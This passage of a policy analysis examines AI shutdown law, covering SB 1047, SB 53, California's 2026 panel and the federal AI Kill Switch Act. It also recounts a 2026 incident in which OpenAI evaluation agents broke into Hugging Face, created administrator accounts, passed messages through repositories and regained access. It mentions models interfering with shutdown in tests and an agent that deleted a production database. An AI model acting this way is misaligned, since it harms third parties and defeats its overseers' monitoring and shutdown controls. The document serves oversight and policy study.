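OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on June 27, three weeks before it did. The staff on call knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but decided to let the run continue. An internal team had seen similar behavior in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. Warnings at Knight Capital also did not lead anyone to stop the system.

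Agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days before OpenAI began stopping the runs. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies connected their investigations.

OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior.

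The evaluation also lacked other safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. In later tests, the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A model can therefore be more dangerous in internal use than when customers use it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta afterward reported that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

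Anthropic's June withdrawal cut off public access but let the company continue internal work, whereas OpenAI's July shutdown stopped internal work and left its products available. A shutdown requirement limited to public access would not have covered the OpenAI incident. That incident soon prompted a federal bill that, according to DW, would let the Department of Homeland Security order such a shutdown.

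### Stopping every copy and cleaning up

A large provider runs many copies of a model at several sites so that the service keeps running if one site fails. This also makes the model harder to stop, because switching off one site may only redirect its users to another. Suppose a model runs on 2,000 servers and a stop command has a 99.9 percent chance of working on each, independently of the others. On average, two servers would keep running, and the chance that all 2,000 stop is only about 14 percent. The provider would have to find any server still running and repeat the command there.

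The provider also has to know where all the copies are. OpenAI controlled every computer involved, yet it found one more copy six days after staff reported that the research models had been shut down. OpenAI describes this copy as a "low-traffic checkpoint", a saved version of a model that few people or programs were using. An inventory built from the busiest systems could easily miss such a copy, which may be just as capable as the others.

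When cloud companies resell a model, the provider needs their cooperation to withdraw it. Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access. AWS agreed, but a reseller in another country might face a conflicting order from its own government or have no one on duty. A drill limited to the provider's own servers would not test whether resellers can and will revoke access.

A service built on a withdrawn model can use a substitute, such as Notion's, to keep its customers working, but their agents also keep running with the same tasks and credentials. That did no harm in June, when the government objected only to two particular models. If an agent were already doing damage, replacing its model might let it continue.

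In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 file repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. The staff then began rebuilding the affected systems. Stopping inference alone would have left all of this in place for other agents to use. On July 19, agents running on a different research model had already regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind.

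OpenAI encrypted the main research model and restricted access to it, but did not report destroying it. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but the model stays shut down only as long as the restrictions on the stored copies hold.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, which no machine in the earlier cases did. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which the interference was with the shutdown of another model. OpenAI attributes its agents' behavior in July to their attempts to solve the evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence of how well the same steps would work against a model acting to keep itself running. However, the agents gained administrator access to part of the infrastructure they ran on, so a stop command that depended on that part would have been within their reach.

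OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. A false alarm on a research run wastes some computing and delays an experiment. The same rule could mistakenly interrupt hospitals and security teams if it applied to a model as widely used as Fable 5, which Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The provider would then have a strong reason to make the alarm less sensitive.

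## California's full-shutdown clause, from SB 1047 to the 2026 recommendations

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement for frontier models in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a narrower law in 2025 omitted the requirement. In November 2026, a panel that Newsom had appointed recommended a shutdown requirement with stronger powers than those in the bill he had vetoed. Small changes in wording between these versions determined which copies of a model a developer had to be able to shut down and who could order the shutdown.

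### How the definition changed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. The definition of "full shutdown" changed along the way:

| Version | What had to stop | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| February | The model, with all copies and derivatives | Computers and storage devices in a person's custody, control or possession, including rented ones |
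| June | Training, the model and its derivatives | The developer had to control the derivatives |
| August | Training, the model and its derivatives | The developer had to control the model and the derivatives |

The February wording comes from the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as introduced. This wording worried people who release or use open-weight models, because they thought a developer might have to build in a switch that worked on other people's computers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version, replied that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), made this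 explicit by limiting the duty to models and derivatives the developer controlled, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

However, the final bill did not define control. The February version had expressly included computers provided remotely by agreement, which would cover a rented data center. Under the August version, a developer could have argued that it did not control copies of its model that a cloud company was reselling. This matters because a developer may need the cloud company's help to cut off access, as when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in 2026 and had to ask AWS to revoke its customers' access.

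Another late change may have created a gap. The final definition of a derivative included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. It included a retrained copy only if the retraining had cost more than $10 million, a minimum absent from the June version. Read literally, this left out a copy that the developer had retrained cheaply and not combined with other software. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes derivatives as copies or modified versions, so the drafters probably did not intend the gap, and a court might have closed it. But the last model that OpenAI found in July 2026 was a little-used checkpoint, the sort of copy that a developer could overlook and that a gap like this might exempt.

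No version specified how quickly a shutdown had to happen, beyond "promptly". The final definition required only that the models stop operating, and did not mention the programs, accounts and passwords that an agent might leave behind.

### What developers had to do before training

The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before starting to train one, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The duty thus applied to unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

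The February version did not require a developer to have a shutdown capability if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might come close to having, specified dangerous capabilities. Legislators later removed this exemption. That made the requirement easier to check, because an auditor no longer had to judge a prediction about an untrained model to decide whether the requirement applied.

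A developer that has not begun training can test the controls on its computers, but it has no finished model to shut down and cannot know how many copies, customers and resellers the model will have. The final bill therefore also required developers to reevaluate their capabilities and safeguards every year. It did not require a shutdown drill, so a developer might have met this duty by reviewing documents. Such a review can miss faults that a proof test would find, such as the dead batteries on the Deepwater Horizon.

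The developer also had to write a safety protocol describing in detail the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. A senior employee had to make sure staff followed it. Knight Capital had no comparable guidance when its trading software malfunctioned. OpenAI's staff might also have acted sooner on June 27, 2026, if a written rule had required them to stop any evaluation whose agents were moving through the network without permission.

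But each developer would have chosen its own conditions for a shutdown, and could have made them so strict that they almost never applied, or so vague that staff still had to argue about them in an emergency. The bill tried to prevent vagueness by requiring protocols objective enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them, but it didn't list any events that had to lead to a shutdown.

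The final bill added a proviso requiring a developer shutting down a model to consider, "as appropriate", whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure. That meant systems such as power grids whose failure would seriously harm safety, public health or the economy. The proviso did not forbid a shutdown or require the developer to find substitutes for its customers in advance. It could have encouraged a controlled stop, like a category 1 stop on a factory machine, but it also gave a reluctant developer a lawful reason to hesitate.

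### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also placed a duty on companies that rent out computing. It defined a computing cluster as a group of connected machines that can be used to train AI and can perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the bill's covered-model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training would take longer because machines rarely run at their theoretical maximum.

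If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to verify the customer's identity and be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using. In February, the operator had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". In June, the shutdown duty covered resources used to train a covered model. By August, it covered resources used to train or operate any model under the customer's control, so it applied to inference too.

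This gave the state a second place to stop a model. A cloud company can cut off machines even if the developer refuses, has no one on duty or has lost control of its administrator accounts. The backup would have been less useful for a developer that owned all its computers, because the same company would have controlled both switches.

Cluster operators would have faced weak penalties for breaching their duty, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to $10 million for related violations. The bill also did not specify who could tell an operator to use the switch. A cloud company that cut off a major customer on its own judgment would have risked losing that customer and perhaps being sued.

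### Objections and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) already called the shutdown capability a "kill switch" in April. It listed technology companies and labor organizations among the supporters. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

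Critics argued that the bill would burden startups and amount to a licensing system. The Assembly committee replied that the bill would cover only models costing over $100 million in computing, and that the required risk assessments resembled what the developers of those models already claimed to do. Complying would have required little extra work from developers who were already doing such assessments, and the bill would have given the state a way to identify any who were not.

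The bill passed, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, mainly because of its scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These objections applied to the whole bill and did not specifically concern whether developers should be able to shut their models down.

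### How the state would have checked and enforced SB 1047

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to assess its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and signed a report, which the attorney general could have obtained in full. The bill required auditors to follow best practices and future state regulations. Those could have required a live shutdown test, but the bill itself did not.

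The bill also required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance describing the materials the officer had reviewed and any testing that supported it. That was an improvement on the certificate Knight's chief executive signed without noticing what it said. However, legislators removed the criminal penalties from the final bill, whereas the February version had made certain certifications subject to the penalty for perjury.

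SB 1047 would have protected workers, including contractors, who reported violations to the attorney general. These workers could have helped reveal a shutdown procedure that existed only on paper. Some Volkswagen engineers had objected internally to the emissions software, and such protections are meant to help objections like theirs reach a regulator.

The main weakness was in the civil penalties. A developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation, but only if the violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose shutdown control had stopped working might therefore have faced no fine until an emergency, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order repairs.

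Suppose maintaining and testing the control costs $3 million a year and the model cost $100 million to train. A first violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million. Under the condition G > p × F, a developer saves money by neglecting the control unless the chance of that fine exceeds 30 percent a year. If a fine requires both a broken control and a dangerous incident, the chance is probably far lower. For a model that cost $1 billion, the break-even chance falls to 3 percent, which is still high for a rare emergency. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to F, but a fine for failing a routine test would give a clearer incentive to keep the control working.

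### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that this law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models.

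A July 2025 version of SB 53, as amended in committee, would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled. The enacted law dropped this wording. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents but does not specifically mention shutdown, so a developer can comply with this part of SB 53 without disclosing whether it has a shutdown control.

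Even the July wording would have been much weaker than SB 1047, since a developer could have complied by answering "no". But a public answer would have let customers and legislators compare companies, and a false "yes" would have given regulators a specific claim to investigate. Disclosure also costs less than building a control, which makes it a plausible compromise when legislators cannot agree on a mandate. Without a test, though, a developer's answer would have had the same weakness as the emissions results Volkswagen reported.

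Other states have taken a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The 2026 executive order and report

In September 2026, after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. It also sought faster state oversight and independent safety audits, according to *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026). An executive order can direct state agencies, but a new legal duty on private developers would normally need a statute.

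Newsom appointed four experts: Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; Stanford professor Rob Reich; former Google and Twitter executive Jason Goldman; and Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced it as a step toward "mandatory safety standards and oversight", a clear change from SB 53.

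The report recommends that developers maintain a layered "Risk Containment Protocol". An independent verification organization (an outside auditor licensed by the state) would test the protocol, and a senior officer of the developer would certify it. State officials could order a shutdown that takes effect before court review. A CalMatters article, republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), says this power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The article also lists a recommendation that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency.

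Requiring a demonstration is a major improvement on SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability but no drill. Requiring several layers also accounts for the different things "off" can mean. But one layer can hide a fault in another, as happened with the two control pods on the Deepwater Horizon, so testers have to check that each layer works alone.

The panel also recommended reporting critical safety incidents within 48 hours. Current law allows 15 days, and SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. A state that can order a shutdown needs early reports, because officials cannot act on misbehavior that a company has not yet disclosed. Other recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and would let the state limit the practice. These would extend oversight to internal work that customers cannot observe.

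### Shutdown orders before court review

The versions also differ in who could order a shutdown. The February 2024 bill let a court order one in a civil case brought by the attorney general. The final SB 1047 left the decision mainly to the developer, though general court orders were still available. Under the 2026 report's recommendations, state officials could order a shutdown first, and a judge would review the order afterward.

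Acting first makes sense if waiting is more dangerous than a mistaken shutdown. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that would occur during a court's review, and C the cost of stopping a harmless model for the same period. An immediate order is worthwhile on average when

q × H > (1 − q) × C.

Suppose a review takes three days, stopping the model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and the threatened harm is $500 million, the amount of damage in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Then C is $60 million, and the order is worthwhile if q is above 60 / 560, or about 11 percent. If hospitals and security teams depend on the model and stopping it costs $200 million a day, q must be above about 55 percent.

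The hard part is estimating q and H. The developer would hold most of the evidence and has a reason to play down the danger, while officials may have political reasons to exaggerate it. In June 2026, the federal government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was serious at all. The restrictions lasted 18 days, so a mistaken emergency order could be very expensive if its review takes weeks.

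Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management website, criticizes the Californian and federal proposals for undefined triggers, untested controls and weak oversight. The criticism of triggers is the strongest, because a demonstration requirement would address the lack of testing. A statute could list the events that justify an order, name the official who may issue it, and make it expire within days unless a judge extends it. California's phone-lock law already gives judges a similar role.

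An immediate shutdown order would be a powerful sanction even without a fine, since the developer would lose revenue from the model until it could resume service. EPA had similar leverage when it refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. But if a company refused to obey or could not, officials would need another way to stop the model. For models on rented machines, SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have provided that.

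### Testing a shutdown independently

An auditor testing a hosted model would first need a complete list of its copies, including research checkpoints and copies that cloud companies run. The auditor could check the developer's list against records of computing use to look for missing copies. The auditor could then order a shutdown, time it, and send requests to every copy to confirm that none responded. As with emissions tests, giving no notice would make the drill harder to prepare for.

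A few successful drills would still be weak evidence. If each drill has the same chance of failing, independently of the others, and n drills all succeed, the auditor can rule out with 95 percent confidence only failure rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is 95 percent after one success and 45 percent after five, and it falls below 10 percent only after 29. Annual drills would take almost three decades to provide that much evidence, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

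Auditors therefore need to examine how the control works as well as whether a drill succeeds. They could test individual servers, sites and resellers often, with little disruption to customers, and stop the whole service less often. The small tests would find many broken parts sooner, though they would not prove that everything would stop together. The officer who certifies the control should see all the results, including failures.

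### Who chooses the auditor

Under SB 1047, developers would have hired their own auditors, so an auditor that found serious faults might not have gotten another contract. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a similar current problem at a California Senate hearing in October 2026. Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

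This pressure can affect an audit even if no one falsifies a result. An auditor might accept a rehearsed drill instead of requiring a surprise one, or describe a slow shutdown as a minor issue. Either choice lowers p, the chance that the state learns of a bypass. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly warned about paid verifiers of offshore oil equipment.

The panel proposed that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggested that California consider assigning auditors to developers, which would prevent companies from rewarding lenient auditors with repeat business or replacing strict ones. Newsom has sped up two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them.

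Having the state assign auditors would not remove every source of pressure on them. Few organizations may have the skills to test frontier models, and their staff may hope to work for the developers later. Auditors also depend on developers for access to computers and internal records, so the law would need to guarantee that access. State officials could also choose auditors because they are cheap or politically convenient, which is a reason to publish how each choice is made.

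The panel also proposed funding CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. The surcharge should have little effect on a compulsory annual test, but it could discourage a developer from paying for additional ones.

### Support and the next legislation

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation, which is not an endorsement of the shutdown power. In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The case could show how far existing law makes a developer pay for harm, but it cannot establish a duty to test a shutdown control before harm occurs.

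As of early December 2026, the recommendations had no legal force. No bill contained them, because legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7.

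## The federal AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026, four months before California's panel reported. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors described the bill as addressing the problems behind two events that summer, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The drafters probably did not have the breach in mind, which may be why the text fits it poorly.

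### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives text applies to AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at current U.S. cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such technology to others over a network and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

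Both thresholds leave gaps. If cloud prices fell by 40 percent, a training run that now costs $150 million would cost $90 million, and an equally capable model could fall outside the bill. SB 1047 had the same weakness, because it covered a model only if the model exceeded both a threshold for computing operations and a cost of $100 million.

The revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue, so it may miss new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the model earned nothing in 2025. If regulators counted each model's revenue separately, Fable 5 would have been exempt during its first months, when its users and its maker knew least about it. If they counted revenue from all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would have been covered immediately, but a new company's first model would still be exempt. The bill's wording, revenue "from such technology",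 allows either reading.

The bill is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because it covers companies that operate a system incorporating someone else's model. So a cloud company that earned $500 million from reselling a frontier model would itself have to be able to cut off that model. SB 1047 left it unclear whether developers had to be able to stop resold copies. The federal bill does not cover companies that only publish a model's weights.

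The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would write the detailed rules. CISA would have to revise the definitions every year, so it could close some of these gaps without going back to Congress.

### The four capabilities

A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. stop inference
2. end users' access
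3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
4. shut the technology down

The bill does not define "shut down". It lists stopping inference and ending access separately, so shutting down presumably means something more, such as removing the weights from the servers. But a company could reasonably claim that doing those two things already amounts to a shutdown.

The list does not include training, and the bill defines covered technology as a system that someone has already "developed", so a model still in training may not count. The omission seems deliberate. In a CNBC interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said, "We don't slow down how they build their models", and described the shutdown power as something to use after a company completes a model and finds a serious flaw. SB 1047 did cover training.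 When OpenAI contained its research model in July 2026, it stopped both training and inference, but the federal bill would have required only the ability to stop inference.

The bill also does not mention what agents leave behind, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff had to remove. A company could comply fully and still have agents' programs running with valid passwords.

CISA would also have to consider requiring measures short of a shutdown. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to a backup system or an earlier version, as Notion did when Fable 5 became unavailable. CISA would have to consider, too, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

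The bill would require CISA only to "consider" these gentler measures, so CISA could still leave them out of its rule. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary would not have to try a milder step first. These requirements are weaker than the sponsors' account of them. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, calls the response "graduated by design", with restrictions first and a shutdown only when nothing less will do.

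### From the incident report to the audit

The bill sets out a procedure for ordering a model to stop and for contesting the order:

| Step | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Report | The company tells DHS about a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it |
| Order | The Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and may then order proportionate action |
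| Compliance | As soon as practicable, the company preserves the weights and operating records, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out the order |
| Audit | DHS verifies compliance through records, inspection or other forensic review |
| Reconsideration | The company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force |
| Answer | The Secretary decides within five days, and silence counts as a refusal |
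| Court review | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of it |

The audit is the best part of this procedure because it is compulsory and does not rely on the company's word that every copy has stopped. An outside inspector might have found the last of OpenAI's research models sooner. But the audit starts only when the company confirms compliance. If the company never does, DHS would have to use its general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas. It would also need inspectors who understand how a frontier model runs across thousands of servers.

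The 15-day limit for reports is too long for an emergency. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, six days after it shut down the last of the models. California's panel recommended a 48-hour limit.

A company that used its full 48 hours to petition could wait seven days for the Secretary's answer. In the earlier Californian example, stopping a harmless model cost $20 million a day and the threatened harm was $500 million. With a three-day review, an immediate order was worthwhile if the chance of real danger exceeded about 11 percent. A seven-day wait raises the cost of a mistaken order to $140 million and the break-even chance to 140 / 640, or about 22 percent.

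A mistaken order could last much longer than that, because the bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. The company's petition to the Secretary does not pause the order, but nothing in the bill prevents the court from suspending it, as federal appeals courts can generally do with agency orders they are reviewing.

### Whether the summer's incidents would have counted

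The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing safety restrictions without authorization and gaining access to its own weights.

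None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible because without it, companies would have to report every alarming result from their own laboratories, and some might test less.

But the Hugging Face breach began in a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. DHS could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment by the time they ran commands on another company's servers. That reply is weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

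The agents' goal could also have led to a dispute. They were trying to solve the evaluation, as OpenAI wanted, and only their methods were unauthorized, so DHS would have had to rely on the examples in the definition, such as changing safety restrictions.

Finally, the bill might not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage in the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. But the bill's definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing, so once one large model brings a company under the bill, the duties might extend to all of its large models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach, was already on sale.

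DHS seems to have the better argument on the first two points, and the third is a closer call. Legislators could settle most of the disagreement by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment and by explicitly mentioning unreleased models.

The bill would be harder to apply to the June dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards while testing it, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused deaths or large losses. An emergency order requires an incident that "has occurred", so evidence that a model could be misused would not be enough. The Commerce Department would probably still have had to use export controls, the "blunt trade instrument" that Lieu wants the bill to replace.

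The definition is also very broad in places, because only one of the four kinds of incident requires a minimum level of harm. Lieu mentions an agent that deleted a software company's production database in April while trying to fix a login problem. If the agent used a covered model, that could be a loss-of-control scenario, although restoring a database doesn't require the Secretary of Homeland Security to intervene. If agents built on one company's model carried out a million tasks a day and concealed something from a monitor in one task out of 100,000, the company would owe DHS ten reports a day, and the Secretary would have a legal basis for an order on any day.

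### Testing, standards and the 30-day cure

The bill does not require anyone to test the four capabilities before an emergency. CISA might be able to add a test by rule, by arguing that a company cannot "maintain" a capability without trying it. A company would have good grounds to challenge such a rule, since the bill requires a detailed audit after an order but none before one. The Deepwater Horizon's deadman system had gone untested because no rule required a test.

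The timetable is also awkward. CISA would have to issue the capability rule within 90 days of enactment, but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down. For about three months, companies could be subject to the rule without any official description of a good shutdown. CISA could put specific requirements in the rule, but 90 days is very little time to write them. NHTSA had three years to write its impaired-driving rule and missed the deadline. A hurried rule would probably repeat the four capabilities in the bill and leave the rest to the companies, although CISA would have to revisit it every year.

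Under the Act's most damaging provision, which concerns compliance, a minor violation, or a "technical defect" that results in a violation, does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A grace period can be useful because it lets engineers report a fault without exposing their employer to a fine. But the 30 days begin with discovery, and a company that never tests its shutdown control is unlikely to discover a fault. If an inspector found that the control had been broken for three years, the company could repair it in four weeks and owe no fine.

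Read literally, the provision also applies to emergency orders. A company might receive an order, find that its control did not work and take 30 days to fix it while the model kept running. Fines for those 30 days could reach $600 million at the maximum penalty, but the company could argue that it had committed no violation. Congress could limit the grace period to faults that a company finds in its own tests and reports before an order arrives, which would give companies a reason to test.

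The public might never hear of such a fault. Under the bill, federal and state open-records laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit. This exemption protects security details and trade secrets, but customers could not compare companies' shutdown records. Congress would receive a report after each order.

### What a violation would cost

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the law, or up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. Unlike the penalties in SB 1047, these fines would not depend on harm or an imminent threat, so DHS could fine a company just for lacking a shutdown control.

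The maximum fine for violating the basic duty is high, at $2 million a day or $730 million for a full year. Under the deterrence condition G > p × F, a company that saves $3 million a year by neglecting its control would find neglect unprofitable once the chance of paying the full-year fine exceeds about 0.4 percent. The 30-day grace period removes much of this deterrent, because F falls to zero for any technical defect the company can repair in time.

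For defying an order, the same maximum is severe for a small company and mild for a large one:

| Yearly revenue from the technology | Revenue per day | Maximum daily fine compared with daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | About 15 times as much |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | Equal |
| $50 billion | $137 million | About 15 percent |

Everyone can see whether a public model is still running, so p is close to 1 and the company only has to compare its gain with the fine. Revenue overstates the gain, because a company that stops a model also stops paying to run it, and some customers will switch to its other models. Suppose the order stops half of a business with $50 billion in annual revenue, and 40 percent of the lost revenue would have remained after running costs. Obeying would lose the company about $27 million a day, which is more than the fine of at most $20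 million a day for refusing.

Open defiance would still be unlikely. DHS could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, and executives who ignored the order would risk being held in contempt. If the model then caused serious harm, the company would have to explain to a jury why it had kept the model running. The weak fine matters more for delay and partial compliance, such as taking an extra week to cut off the most profitable customers. DHS could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, and would have to consider the company's good-faith efforts. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would affect large and small companies more equally.

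### Who should decide

The bill's supporters want the government to have a clear legal power to stop a dangerous model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued in the sponsors' press release that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that companies able to stop their agents would deploy them faster and win more customers. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, also backed the bill, but its U.S. director, Connor Leahy, said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

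The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll was about the capability, so it provides little evidence about whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

That power has drawn most of the criticism. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the decision would belong to the Trump administration, which had already blacklisted Anthropic. The headline of WCBM's conservative commentary *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill does limit the power by requiring the Secretary to find that a listed incident occurred, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress. But the Secretary only has to consult the other two officials,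 and the looser definitions of an incident would give a determined Secretary plenty of discretion.

The power to suspend individual accounts raises a civil-liberties problem. A company would have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but the bill does not require the user to have been involved in that incident. It also gives only the company, not the user, a right to appeal. Congress could require a judge's order first, as California's phone-lock law generally does.

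TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the question of how businesses that build on frontier models would keep operating after an order. The company that received the order would have to notify them, but only "to the extent practicable" and with no minimum notice period. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for its view of the bill, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

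The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) rejected the idea of a kill switch altogether. One danger is that a control able to stop a model everywhere is a valuable target. Someone who stole the credentials could shut down a service that hospitals rely on, and the bill does not require anyone to secure the control. Semafor raised the opposite concern, that a capable model might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. The bill would treat sabotage of a shutdown as an incident but would not require companies to prevent the model from accessing the control.

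Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clear about who decides, but much less clear about what "shut down" means and which events justify it.

### The European Union's two powers

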